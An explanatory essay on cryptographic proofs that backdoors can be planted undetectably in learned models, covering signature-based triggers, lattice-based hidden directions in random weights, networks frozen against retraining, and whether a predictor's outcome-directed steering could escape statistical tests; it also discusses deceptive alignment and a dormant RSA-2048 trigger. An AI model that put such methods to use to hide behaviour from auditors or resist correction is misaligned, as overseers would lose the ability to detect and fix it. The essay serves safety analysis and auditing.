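# Cryptographic proofs of undetectable bias in learned models, and whether steering can stay hidden from statistical tests

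## What it means for a bias to be undetectable

A predictor is a trained model that returns a probability for a statement or an outcome, such as 0.85 that a conjecture is true or 0.30 that a bridge will need major repairs within five years. Every predictor gets some of these numbers slightly wrong. Often the cause is random approximation error, which comes from limited data, computing power or model size and is not directed towards any particular outcome. But if a predictor slightly underestimates the risk of repairs only for bridges built by one contractor, cities that rely on it will hire that contractor more often than they should. Outcome-directed distortion is error that systematically pushes the world towards a particular outcome, and steering is its average effect on that outcome. A single estimate is not enough to tell the two kinds of error apart, since either could produce 0.30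 where a better-informed forecaster would give 0.32. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that trained models can contain some kinds of hidden mechanism that no feasible test will reveal. Those proofs only partly answer the harder question of whether a distortion that moves outcomes could stay hidden in the same way.

The question matters a good deal for Scientist AI, a predictor proposed by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It is meant to explain the world from data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing any goals. In one proposed use, the predictor estimates the chance that another AI system's planned action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the chance is too high. Small, scattered errors in those estimates are tolerable, but errors on exactly the queries that would let a harmful plan through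 are not.

The follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), allows the predictor to be wrong. It defines an honest predictor as one whose answers never depend on what those answers will bring about, and its safety argument excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The design therefore tolerates errors that aren't aimed at any outcome. The paper also suggests that intention has a "statistically recognizable behavioral signature", because it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. That may well be true, but a signature can exist without anyone being able to find it, a distinction that cryptographers have spent decades making precise.

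### Tests and their advantage

A test is any procedure that tries to tell a biased model from a clean one (cryptographers say "distinguisher"). It takes a model, or answers from a model, and returns 1 for "biased" or 0 for "clean". To score a test, imagine one box of biased models and one of clean models, and draw from each at random. The test's advantage is how much more often it returns 1 on the biased draws:

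advantage = | Pr[test returns 1 on a biased model] − Pr[test returns 1 on a clean model] |

A test that always returns "biased" has an advantage of zero, as does a coin toss. A test that flags 60 per cent of biased models and 50 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1. If a model is equally likely to be biased or clean, this second test classifies it correctly 55 per cent of the time.

A tester can build on even a small advantage by drawing more independent models from the same box. An advantage of 0.1 becomes near-certainty after a few hundred draws, because the number of draws required grows roughly as one over the square of the advantage. Cryptographers therefore require the advantage to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n, the length of the secret key. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not, even though it is tiny at any realistic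 key length. An efficient test runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so it cannot repeat an experiment often enough to turn a negligible advantage into a useful one.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) brought these definitions to machine learning. Its subject is the backdoor, a mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change a model's output on chosen inputs. The key is a random string, and nobody can use or recognise the mechanism without it.

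The definition concerns a family of models, one for each n, and what happens as n grows. To get a number for a single model of fixed size, somebody has to pick a key length and estimate how much computation the best known attack would take.

The probabilities are also taken over the random choice of the key. Anyone who learns the key can detect the bias immediately, so undetectability applies only to testers who lack the key and face a freshly drawn model. If a bias that nobody planted took the same form in every training run, no secret key would hide it, and a tester who found it in one model could use the same check to find it in the others.

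### Access, computing power and the clean reference

Calling a bias "undetectable" means little unless we specify what the tester can see, how long the tester can compute, and what counts as a clean model.

Whether a tester can detect a bias depends heavily on the tester's access to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank might look only at averages, such as the error rate on past applications held back from training. With black-box access, it can submit any application and read the decision. With white-box access, it can also see the architecture and all the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberately crude backdoor in which the model checks the least significant bits of its input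 for a password and, if the password is there, returns whatever answer the sender asked for. A bank that only submits applications would have to guess the password, while one that reads the code would find it written there. A bias that survives white-box testing also survives black-box testing, because a tester who has the weights can always run the model.

Guarantees of undetectability differ in how much computing power they allow the tester. A bias is computationally undetectable if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed, for instance by trying every possible key, so the guarantee depends on some problem being hard. A bias is statistically undetectable if no test has more than a stated small advantage, however long it runs. This requires the distributions of biased and unbiased models to be nearly identical. The difference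 is usually measured by total variation distance, which is half the total absolute difference between the two probability densities and equals the largest advantage any test could achieve. A loaded die, an example from Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, can be detected after enough rolls. Cryptographers can construct pairs of distributions that also really differ but that, as far as anyone knows, nobody can tell apart in feasible time.

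The statistical and computational guarantees limit different things, so the statistical one isn't simply stronger. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a statistical guarantee for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. It holds even against testers with unlimited computing power and access to all the weights. The advantage it allows is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or roughly one in a hundred for a layer that compresses a million numbers into a hundred. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient tester can get an advantage of roughly this size, so it is not negligible by cryptographers' usual standard. A single model gives the tester almost no evidence, but a trainer who released tens of thousands of models, each with its own key, could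 leave enough to notice because the evidence accumulates across models.

The clean reference is the distribution of honestly trained models, or of honest outputs, with which a tester compares the suspect. It gets the least attention, but it can determine whether a bias counts as detectable. Suppose a city asks a predictor how likely each of several hundred road schemes is to overrun its budget. Years later, the accounts show that one supplier's models underestimated the risk by two percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of half a point between models. The city's test flags any model whose average estimate is more than one point too low.

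If the clean reference is a set of honest models trained on audited accounts, whose average error centres on zero with the same half-point spread, the test flags about 98 per cent of the supplier's models and 2 per cent of the clean ones, an advantage of roughly 0.95. If the reference is instead honest models trained on contractors' press releases, which play down overruns, those models also come out two points too low with a half-point spread. The same test then flags 98 per cent of both groups. Its advantage is zero, and no other test on the average error can do better, because the two distributions of that error are identical. Changing the reference has made the supplier's bias undetectable, but the supplier's estimates are the same as before and still lead the city to build too many roads.

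Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be white-box undetectable in networks produced by any training method, provided that the honest trainer also obfuscates every model before release. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its workings become unreadable. They consider such a result unlikely for arbitrary training without this step. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the "honest" models in this comparison are contrived, because they must also contain obfuscated circuits. Goldwasser and colleagues had raised a similar complaint about an earlier construction, whose obfuscated programs did not look like anything that natural training produces. The theorem is correct, but it is of little use when the models used for comparison are ordinary ones that have not been obfuscated.

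Even for ordinary networks, the reference is partly a matter of choice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that pre-trained models have no canonical distribution of clean weights, so anyone who claims undetectability has to supply one. Scientist AI's designers do name an ideal target, the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a given prior and dataset by exact reasoning, but computing it exactly is usually intractable. A tester would probably have to use a substitute, such as other predictors trained in the same way, and any distortion they all shared would then count as clean.

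### What the proofs assume

Most guarantees of computational undetectability rely on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, on average, hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, because the product is quick to compute and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the factors. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist because candidates are widely used and have withstood long and determined attack. Proving that they exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, and Communications of the ACM describes such a proof as currently out of reach.

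A pseudorandom function is a keyed function that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random function without the key. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, because any one-way function can be used to build one, so they require no further assumption.

A digital signature scheme gives its user a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient forger can sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of its choice. This security also depends only on the existence of one-way functions, so it is as credible as that assumption.

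Liu and Pass (2020) note in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions are necessary for these tools as well as sufficient. If none existed, according to *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026), little of cryptography would remain beyond a few methods that rely on no hard problem, such as the one-time pad. Doubting the assumption behind the black-box backdoor theorems therefore means doubting nearly all modern encryption too.

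Failed attacks don't prove that a cipher is secure. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography* recounts that in 1868, after more than three centuries of failed attempts to break the Vigenère cipher, the mathematician Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) called it unbreakable. Friedrich Kasiski, a German infantry officer, had already broken it.

Today's evidence that these backdoors are hard to detect is better than Dodgson's evidence that the Vigenère cipher was hard to break. Several of the white-box results rely on the hardness of lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers publicly attacked these problems during the effort to choose encryption standards that would withstand quantum computers, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that a break would have consequences across modern computing. These problems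 also have mathematical support that the Vigenère cipher lacked. For the versions used in these backdoors, a method that solved random instances would also solve the hardest instances of the underlying lattice problem. A break is still possible, but it seems unwise for a defender to count on one.

### Can be built, and does arise

The standard existence proof in this field shows that an efficient procedure can output a model and a working key, and that no test in the stated class can distinguish the model from the reference. A party that controls training, or the random numbers used in it, can therefore build such a model.

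If a hidden mechanism can escape detection by every test in a class, passing those tests does not show that a model lacks one. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. They are more cautious about how widely their white-box construction applies, calling it a "proof-of-concept".

The constructions don't settle whether, or how often, ordinary training produces such a model. In them, a person chooses the key at random and keeps it outside the model, and ordinary training has no such person. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, studies planted backdoors partly because they resemble deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to behave uncooperatively later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*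 says that its results bear on that possibility only as far as the analogy holds. The analogy is weakest where it matters for a predictor like Scientist AI, because the worry there is a distortion that no one designed. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are extremely rare among all the predictors that training might reach. An existence proof neither refutes nor supports that claim, because it provides only one example, which is compatible with any degree of rarity.

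Existence proofs also leave open whether the hidden mechanism affects anything, and the definition of undetectability limits how much it can affect ordinary data. If honest training gives accurate models, a tampered model that no efficient test can tell from them must be accurate too. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore make up a vanishing share of ordinary data. The bank's loan model treats nearly every applicant exactly as an honest model would until someone with the key alters an application. A predictor that steers would have no one altering its inputs, so its distortions would have to lie in its answers to ordinary questions. For many of those questions, the true outcome eventually becomes known.

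## Proofs that a hidden trigger survives any efficient querying

In their version of the loan example, Goldwasser and colleagues call the outside firm Snoogle. Snoogle delivers a classifier that does well on the bank's held-out applications, then secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which minor details of an application to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The bank may suspect a backdoor like this and test the model on invented applications. But if one-way functions exist, Snoogle can build the backdoor so that no feasible amount of testing has a realistic chance of finding it.

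### How the construction works

A simpler version shows the idea without cryptography. Snoogle divides the numbers in an application into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. The model counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks whether the count is odd or even to see if it matches the group's secret bit. If all n groups match, the model returns the sign of one particular input number, which Snoogle can set as it likes, instead of its normal answer. Any given application has a 2^−n chance of matching a randomly chosen string, but Snoogle can make any application match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. However, anyone who reads the model's code or sees enough doctored applications can work out the string and use the backdoor too.

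A digital signature removes this weakness. Let h be the honest model, which takes a string of bits and returns a number from −1 to 1. (For a predictor, −1 stands for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1.) Snoogle then proceeds as follows:

1. It generates a secret signing key and a public verification key for a scheme whose signatures are n bits long.
2. It treats every input as having three parts, (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, is n bits long, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. In an ordinary application, y and σ are just whatever digits happen to be in those positions.
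3. It builds a new model, h̃, which runs the signature check alongside h:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

4. To doctor an application, it sets y to 0 for approval or 1 for refusal, signs (w, y) with the secret key, and writes the signature into σ.

The doctored application differs from the original in at most n + 1 bits, and Snoogle can choose positions where changes look harmless. Snoogle doesn't need the training data or have to retrain anything, because the signature check can run alongside any finished classifier. A neural network can also perform the check, since it can compute anything a logic circuit can. With some signature schemes based on lattice problems, Goldwasser and colleagues need only four layers to implement the check.

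*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) tested this on image classifiers, with the message and signature hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the clean model's accuracy was 92.26 per cent. The backdoored model scored 92.29 per cent on images with the signature in the wrong place and 0.80 per cent on images with it in the right place. The second score is below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing because the hidden message included the correct label so that the model could avoid it. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a valid signature cut accuracy from 80.11 to 1.03 per cent.

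Their experiment also shows how much room a signature needs. Ed25519, a common scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which fit among the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Signatures from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, are 19,360 bits long and fitted only in the larger ImageNet pictures. A loan form with a name, an age, an income, an address and an amount could hardly hold even the shorter signature without visible changes, though an application with scanned documents attached would have plenty of room. Short inputs also make exhaustive testing possible. If a bank decided loans on thirty yes-or-no answers, it could try all of the roughly one billion possible applications.

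### Why finding a trigger means forging a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a corresponding backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The signature scheme requires only one-way functions, so no further assumption is necessary.

The proof shows how to use any successful test to forge a signature. The models h and h̃ give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature. A test gets the same answers from both until it submits an input with a valid signature, so its advantage can't exceed the probability that it ever submits one.

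Suppose a forger has the verification key but not the signing key. The forger can train h, build h̃ around it and run the test on h̃. Checking a signature takes only the verification key, so the forger can check each query the test makes and stop at the first one that contains a valid signature. That signature is a forgery, because nobody made it with the signing key. An efficient test with a more than negligible advantage would therefore give an efficient forger at least the same chance of success, which is impossible if the signature scheme is secure.

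Suppose that the scheme offers 128-bit security, a common target, and that a tester can do no better than guess one string out of 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A tester who made a billion guesses a second for a century would make about 3.2 × 10^18 guesses and have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of success. A million such testers working together would have a chance of about 1 in 10^14.

The forger in this argument can read all of h̃, including the verification key, so even a bank with the weights could not find an application on which h̃ and h disagree. The bank might well notice the signature check, which Snoogle has not tried to disguise. It would then know that its model had a backdoor and what the backdoor did, but still could not produce an application that triggered it. Disguising the check as well requires different constructions, which the same paper provides for some simple kinds of network.

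The theorem covers testers who look only at the model's answers, but real systems also reveal other information, such as how long they take to respond. In the experiment by Ngo and colleagues, extracting and checking a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. Because the program does this for every image, a tester who times the responses might notice the delay without ever finding a trigger. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel computing to reduce it further.

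### Why seeing triggers does not help anyone make more

A backdoor is non-replicable if watching others use it does not help anyone use it themselves. Suppose an investigator gets Snoogle to doctor many applications, choosing each one after studying the last. The definition requires that this investigator's chance of producing a new doctored application differ only negligibly from that of an investigator who has only the model.

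The definition includes this comparison because most classifiers have natural adversarial examples, inputs that a small change pushes into the wrong class. An investigator might find some of these without Snoogle's help. The definition also excludes resubmitting an application that Snoogle has already doctored.

Non-replicability again follows from the security of the signatures, because a new doctored application would contain a forged signature. The proof needs a strong form of this security, in which a forger can't even find a second signature for a message that already has one. Anything else the investigator finds must be a natural weakness of the model. Snoogle's examples don't help find it, because an investigator working alone could have generated a fresh pair of keys, put the new verification key into the model and produced as many practice examples as needed.

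By contrast, the crude password backdoor that Kalavasis and colleagues describe fails this requirement, because each doctored application contains the password and anyone who spots the password can doctor any other application.

Non-replicability means that a defender can't learn a general rule for making triggers by collecting examples, but one captured example can still be good evidence that a backdoor exists. Ngo and colleagues found that a single wrong pixel stopped the trigger from working. If a bank caught a doctored application from someone the honest model would refuse, it could change one signed digit and see the approval disappear. The paper that introduced the backdoor also proposes a defence that exploits this fragility by adding random noise to inputs. The undetectability theorem therefore protects the backdoor only from testers who have never had a working trigger.

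### Why the backdoor leaves averages unchanged

The security of the signatures also requires triggers to be very rare in ordinary data. If ordinary applications contained valid signatures with more than negligible probability, a forger could succeed by collecting applications.

Let p be the probability that an ordinary input contains a valid signature, and suppose the model returns probabilities between 0 and 1. Its average estimate can differ from the honest model's by at most p, because the two models agree on every input without a valid signature and no estimate can move by more than 1. The same limit applies to the differences in their error rates and in their average bias towards any outcome. Within a group that makes up a share s of the data, the limit is p/s. For example, if one contractor built 1 per cent of all bridges, the average estimated repair risk for that contractor's bridges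 could shift by at most 100p, which is about 3 × 10^−37 when p is 2^−128.

The effects also don't build up over time. If people asked the predictor a trillion ordinary questions a day for a century, the probability that even one answer would differ from the honest model's would be about 1 in 10^22. A chain of decisions based on those answers could change only if at least one answer did. So the backdoor produces essentially no steering on ordinary questions, however much control it gives someone with the key.

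A malicious trainer can also hide errors on most inputs, but only from a tester who has no fresh cases with known answers. Goldwasser and colleagues compare their backdoor with earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, which describes a malicious model that fits its training data perfectly and mislabels everything else, but that no efficient test can distinguish from a model that generalises well. Most users of a predictor eventually get fresh cases, as a bank does when borrowers repay their loans or default, and a modest number would expose the errors.

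The signature backdoor avoids such exposure because it has no effect until someone with the key supplies a trigger. The doctored input then becomes part of the bank's own records, where the theorem no longer guarantees that the backdoor stays hidden. The theorem also does not cover a predictor that distorts its answers to ordinary questions.

Further training may not remove a dormant backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the model's error. On data without valid signatures, the signature check always rejects, so small changes to its weights typically don't affect the error and training leaves them alone. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function but that gradient descent can't change at all. The conversion adds one layer and increases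 the network's size by a constant factor. The new network takes a majority vote of three copies of the old one. Changing any one weight inside a copy affects only that copy, and the other two still determine the output. A bank that tried to update such a model on new data would find that nothing changed. The ordinary signature backdoor is less conspicuous because only the check is frozen and the rest of the model can still learn. Whether the paper's white-box backdoors can survive further training is an open question. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built one of them but did not test this.

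### Who would hold the key if nobody planted the backdoor?

A signature check makes no difference to the model's error, so training on ordinary data creates no pressure to remove one and no obvious pressure to build one. In the loan example, Snoogle installs the check deliberately and later sells triggers. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors of this family enter through the weights or the randomness used in training, both of which a malicious trainer controls. Without such a trainer, something else would have to install the mechanism and set it off.

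The predictor could not easily activate the trigger itself. In the construction, its weights contain only the verification key, which can't produce signatures, and it doesn't write its own inputs. If a model also contained the signing key, it could sign its outputs, and pasting them into a later question would activate the trigger. That is conceivable for a system that writes long texts, but a predictor that returns one probability at a time has very little room for a signature of several hundred bits.

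The trigger could also occur naturally. In ARC's analogy with deceptive alignment, the trigger is a clue that training has ended, and the training process takes the place of the adversary. Unlike a signature, such a clue may be easy to fake, in which case testers can include it in their queries and see what happens. And if the clue appears in most questions after deployment, triggered inputs are no longer rare, so the argument that averages stay the same fails.

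A clue that testers can't fake would work more like a signature. The essay *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* credits Paul Christiano with the standard example, a model that behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that nobody is known to have factored. In adversarial training, a second model searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and the first model is penalised for them. The search would miss this trigger because the second model can't factor the number either. Nobody has to hold a secret key, since the trigger becomes available when somebody factors the number and publishes the factors.

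The essay calls its example somewhat contrived and doesn't explain why training would produce such a model, but the example shows that a dormant trigger can exist without a human adversary. This model would answer every question as an honest one would until someone factored the number. Once the factors were public, testers could try them too.

If training did produce a mechanism that depended on a secret, that secret would probably have left traces in the training data, the random numbers or the successive versions of the weights. A developer who kept those records might then have the key without knowing it. ARC notes that anyone with the secret key can easily detect its own theoretical backdoor, and suggests that information about how a model was trained might help in a similar way.

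## Proofs that a hidden trigger survives inspection of the weights

No feasible number of queries can reveal the signature check in Snoogle's loan model, but the bank could still find it by reading the network. To survive white-box testing, a backdoor has to leave the weights looking like those of an honestly trained model. Cryptographers have proved that this is possible for a few restricted kinds of network, most of which have a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. Such a layer can hide a backdoor well because nobody expects its individual weights to mean anything.

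### A secret direction among random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues planted their main white-box backdoor in a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The trainer fills the first layer with random numbers, leaves them alone, and trains only the weights that combine the layer's outputs. Each unit i in the first layer has a list of weights g_i, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a random shift b_i. For an input x, the unit returns

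φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

where g_i·x means multiplying each number in the input by its weight and adding up the results. The model then takes a weighted total of all the units' outputs and approves the loan if the total is positive.

To plant the backdoor, Snoogle picks a secret list of numbers s, as long as the input, and draws each g_i so that g_i·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then shifts the angle inside every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Every unit's output changes sign, so the total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. In a version of the model that returns a probability, 0.85 would become 0.15. The backdoor can fail only on applications so close to the borderline that tiny rounding errors determine the result.

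Snoogle can use exactly the data and training program that the bank prescribes, even a program designed to resist adversarial examples, and tamper only with the random numbers. It can then show the bank those numbers and all the weights, and no efficient test will distinguish them from those produced by honest training.

Anyone who knows s can compute g_i·s for every unit and see that the values bunch into thin, evenly spaced slices, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Along a slightly different direction, the values form an ordinary bell curve. For example, if s involves 10,000 of the input's numbers, the construction gives it a length of about 200, while the slices are only one unit apart. A guess that is off by half a degree adds noise of nearly two units, enough to blur the slices completely. A tester who doesn't know s therefore has to find almost exactly the right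 direction in 10,000 dimensions.

The proof that this is hard relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors. A solver receives many random vectors, each paired with a number between 0 and 1, and has to decide whether the numbers are random or whether each is the fractional part of the vector's scaled-up position along a secret direction, plus a little noise. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would also solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. Snoogle's weights are in effect the vectors whose paired number falls close to one half, so a bank that could tell them from weights chosen honestly could solve the lattice problems too. The proof also rules out the spectral methods that earlier researchers had proposed for finding backdoors, which look for directions in which a model's internal numbers vary unusually.

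The guarantee is only computational. With enough units, an honest first layer has no direction like s, so a tester with unlimited time could search every direction, find s, and detect Snoogle's backdoor. As far as anyone knows, no tester can do this in feasible time.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The secret direction involves only a few of the input's numbers, and the first-layer weights vary slightly more along it than along other directions. Adding the secret to an input makes the numbers entering the ReLU units vary more widely, which lets Snoogle raise the output. Finding such a direction is known as sparse principal component analysis. It is assumed to be hard based on the assumed difficulty of planted clique, the problem of finding a group of people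 who all know one another in an otherwise random network of acquaintances. Choudhary and colleagues also used sparse principal component analysis in 2026 to hide backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers.

### Outsiders can do better than the key holder

The lattice backdoor has a weakness that the signature backdoor doesn't. Snoogle alters every application by adding the same key, s, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover s by subtracting the original from the altered version.

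Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later raised a more serious criticism, that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the lattice version than the key provides. This counts against Goldwasser and colleagues' argument that their backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do. Bogdanov and colleagues, who report the criticism, conclude that the key holder has no real advantage. The attack probably works because the cosines change very quickly as the input moves, so anyone with the weights can calculate which small change will push the total across the borderline.

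The outsider's method must work about as well on honest models. If it succeeded noticeably more often on backdoored ones, running it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. The theorem still holds, but the backdoor gives Snoogle little advantage, because its "profile-cleaning" customers could get the same service from any competent outsider with a copy of the weights, whether or not Snoogle had tampered with the model.

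### Building a matrix around a secret

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to prove both that nobody can detect the backdoor and that nobody without the key can achieve the same effect. Their key gives a substantial change to the input that barely changes the output, whereas earlier backdoors used a small change to the input to cause a large change in the output. Two different inputs with almost identical outputs are called a collision. For example, a customer with the key could change every figure on a long application and still get the same assessment.

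The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a frozen matrix A of random, normally distributed numbers that compresses n input numbers into m. Engineers sometimes use such matrices to shrink data because they approximately preserve the distances between inputs, a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much (mathematicians say "bi-Lipschitz"). They can otherwise learn freely.
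- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values from 0 to 255 in a digital photograph.

The trainer then makes the first layer and its key together:

1. Toss a coin n times to get a secret list z, in which every entry is +1 or −1.
2. For each of the m rows of the matrix, choose a target b extremely close to zero. The permitted range is κ√n on either side, where κ is about 2^(−n/m).
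3. Draw an honest random row a, and compute a·z. This is usually about √n in size.
4. Add or subtract the same small amount from every entry of a, following the signs in z, so that a·z becomes exactly b.
5. Train the rest of the network as usual.

With a million inputs, the adjustment in the fourth step changes each weight by only about 0.001, while the weights themselves are typically about 1 in size. But across a million entries, these adjustments all pull in the same direction and cancel almost the whole of a·z. Because this happens in every row, Az is almost zero. For any input x, the first layer then gives

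A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x. The key holder can also add z several times over to make the change more conspicuous, and the model will still hardly respond.

The second condition lets us prove that outsiders can't do the same. Suppose an outsider found two inputs with nearly equal outputs. The later layers could not have erased the difference between the inputs, so the first layer must have. That difference would then be a list of whole numbers that A shrinks almost to nothing. The planted matrix is statistically so close to an honest random one that any efficient method of finding such a list for the planted matrix would also work for an honest one, with a somewhat lower chance of success. Finding one for an honest matrix would break the same kind of lattice assumption as before.

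This condition excludes most predictors. A network that turns a hundred internal numbers into one probability has to discard most of the differences between inputs. The key would still work, and the tampering would be just as hard to detect, but outsiders could easily find other pairs of inputs with the same probability, so the key would no longer give its holder a proven advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues face the same problem with classifiers, whose final layer might have only ten outputs. They also prove a version for m = 1, in which the model reduces the whole input to a single random sum, but a predictor that used only that sum could learn very little.

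### How close the planted matrix is to an honest one

Here, z is a solution for a matrix if the matrix shrinks z to the tiny range that the trainer used. The procedure above can produce a matrix in more ways if the matrix has more solutions, because the trainer could have started with any of them. The procedure therefore weights each matrix in exact proportion to N, its number of solutions. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, planted and honest matrices would have identical distributions.

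The number does vary, and most of the proof is devoted to showing that it varies very little. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the ratio of the average of N² to the square of the average of N, which would be exactly 1 if N never varied. The largest advantage any test can have is then at most

√(½ ln(E[N²] / E[N]²))

where E means the average over honest matrices. This comes to about √(m/n), multiplied by a factor that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n/m.

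For n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.01. Including the proof's constants and logarithm, with κ set to twice 2^(−10,000), gives a bound of about 0.017. Therefore, if half of all models were backdoored, even a tester who knows the whole procedure would classify a model correctly at most about 51 per cent of the time.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that a tester can come close to this limit just by summing the squares of the first-layer weights. In an honest matrix, this sum averages mn, which is 100 million in the example. A planted row has almost no variation in one of its n directions, the direction of z, which lowers the expected sum by about 1 per row, or 100 altogether. The sum varies by about 14,000 between honest matrices, so a shortfall of 100 gives the tester an advantage of only about 0.003.

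The advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographers' sense. With the signature backdoor, Snoogle can make detection a billion times harder by adding a few dozen bits to the key. Here, the advantage shrinks only as 1/√n, so with m at 100, the model would need inputs of 10^20 numbers to bring √(m/n) down to one in a billion. Snoogle also needs a fresh key for every model. If it reused one key for 10,000 models, the bank could stack their first layers to get a million equations for the million unknown entries of z, then solve them with ordinary linear algebra.

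The backdoor's strength, by contrast, is enormous. Bogdanov and colleagues define strength as the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the key holder might have to accept. A strength above 1 means that the key is worth having. They prove that it is at least of the order of

α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1))

where d is the number of layers, α and γ describe how far the later layers can distort differences, and ε is any small positive number. In the example, 2^(n/m) is 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010. The terms in n and m reduce this by a factor of only about 10,000. At a common setting of α = 0.01, each layer costs a further factor of 100, so a 50-layer network with γ close to 1 would still leave a strength of about 10^2,900.

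No real network would achieve this, because each weight would need more than 10,000 binary digits, and ordinary 32-bit weights keep about 24. After rounding to that precision, the entries of Az would be at best tens of millions of times smaller than usual. The best efficient method known for outsiders shrinks them by a factor of only about √(n/m), or roughly 100 in the example. Rounding can't make the backdoor easier to detect, since a tester with the exact weights could always round them first.

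### Clean models contain the same collisions

Honest matrices have solutions too. For a given list z, the chance that one honest row shrinks it into the required range is about 0.8κ, so the chance that all m rows do is (0.8κ)^m. There are 2^n possible lists, so the average number of solutions is

2^n · (0.8κ)^m

When κ is twice 2^(−10,000), this is about 1.6^100, or 2 × 10^20. Because the number of solutions varies so little, the calculation that gave the bound of 0.017 also implies that more than 99.9 per cent of honest matrices have at least one solution.

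A clean network of this kind therefore almost certainly contains collisions as extreme as those in a backdoored one, but nobody knows where they are and, if the lattice assumption holds, nobody can feasibly find them. Snoogle knows a collision in the backdoored network only because it chose z first and built the matrix around it.

Suppose an investigator with unlimited computing power listed every solution for Snoogle's matrix and knew for certain that Snoogle had planted one of them. Each solution would still be equally likely to be the planted one. The backdoor consists of Snoogle's knowledge of that solution, and the weights hold almost no evidence of that knowledge. The earlier backdoors do change the network. The signature backdoor needs an extra mechanism, and the lattice version leaves a pattern that honestly trained weights don't have, even if nobody can find it.

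The bank would do better to look for evidence outside the model, such as Snoogle's records of how it generated the matrix. Snoogle could also reveal the secret itself. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use z to prove ownership of a model. Anyone could check the claim by querying the model with an input of all zeros and then with z, and seeing that the outputs nearly match. Since no efficient method would find such a z in a finished model, producing one is good evidence of having made the first layer.

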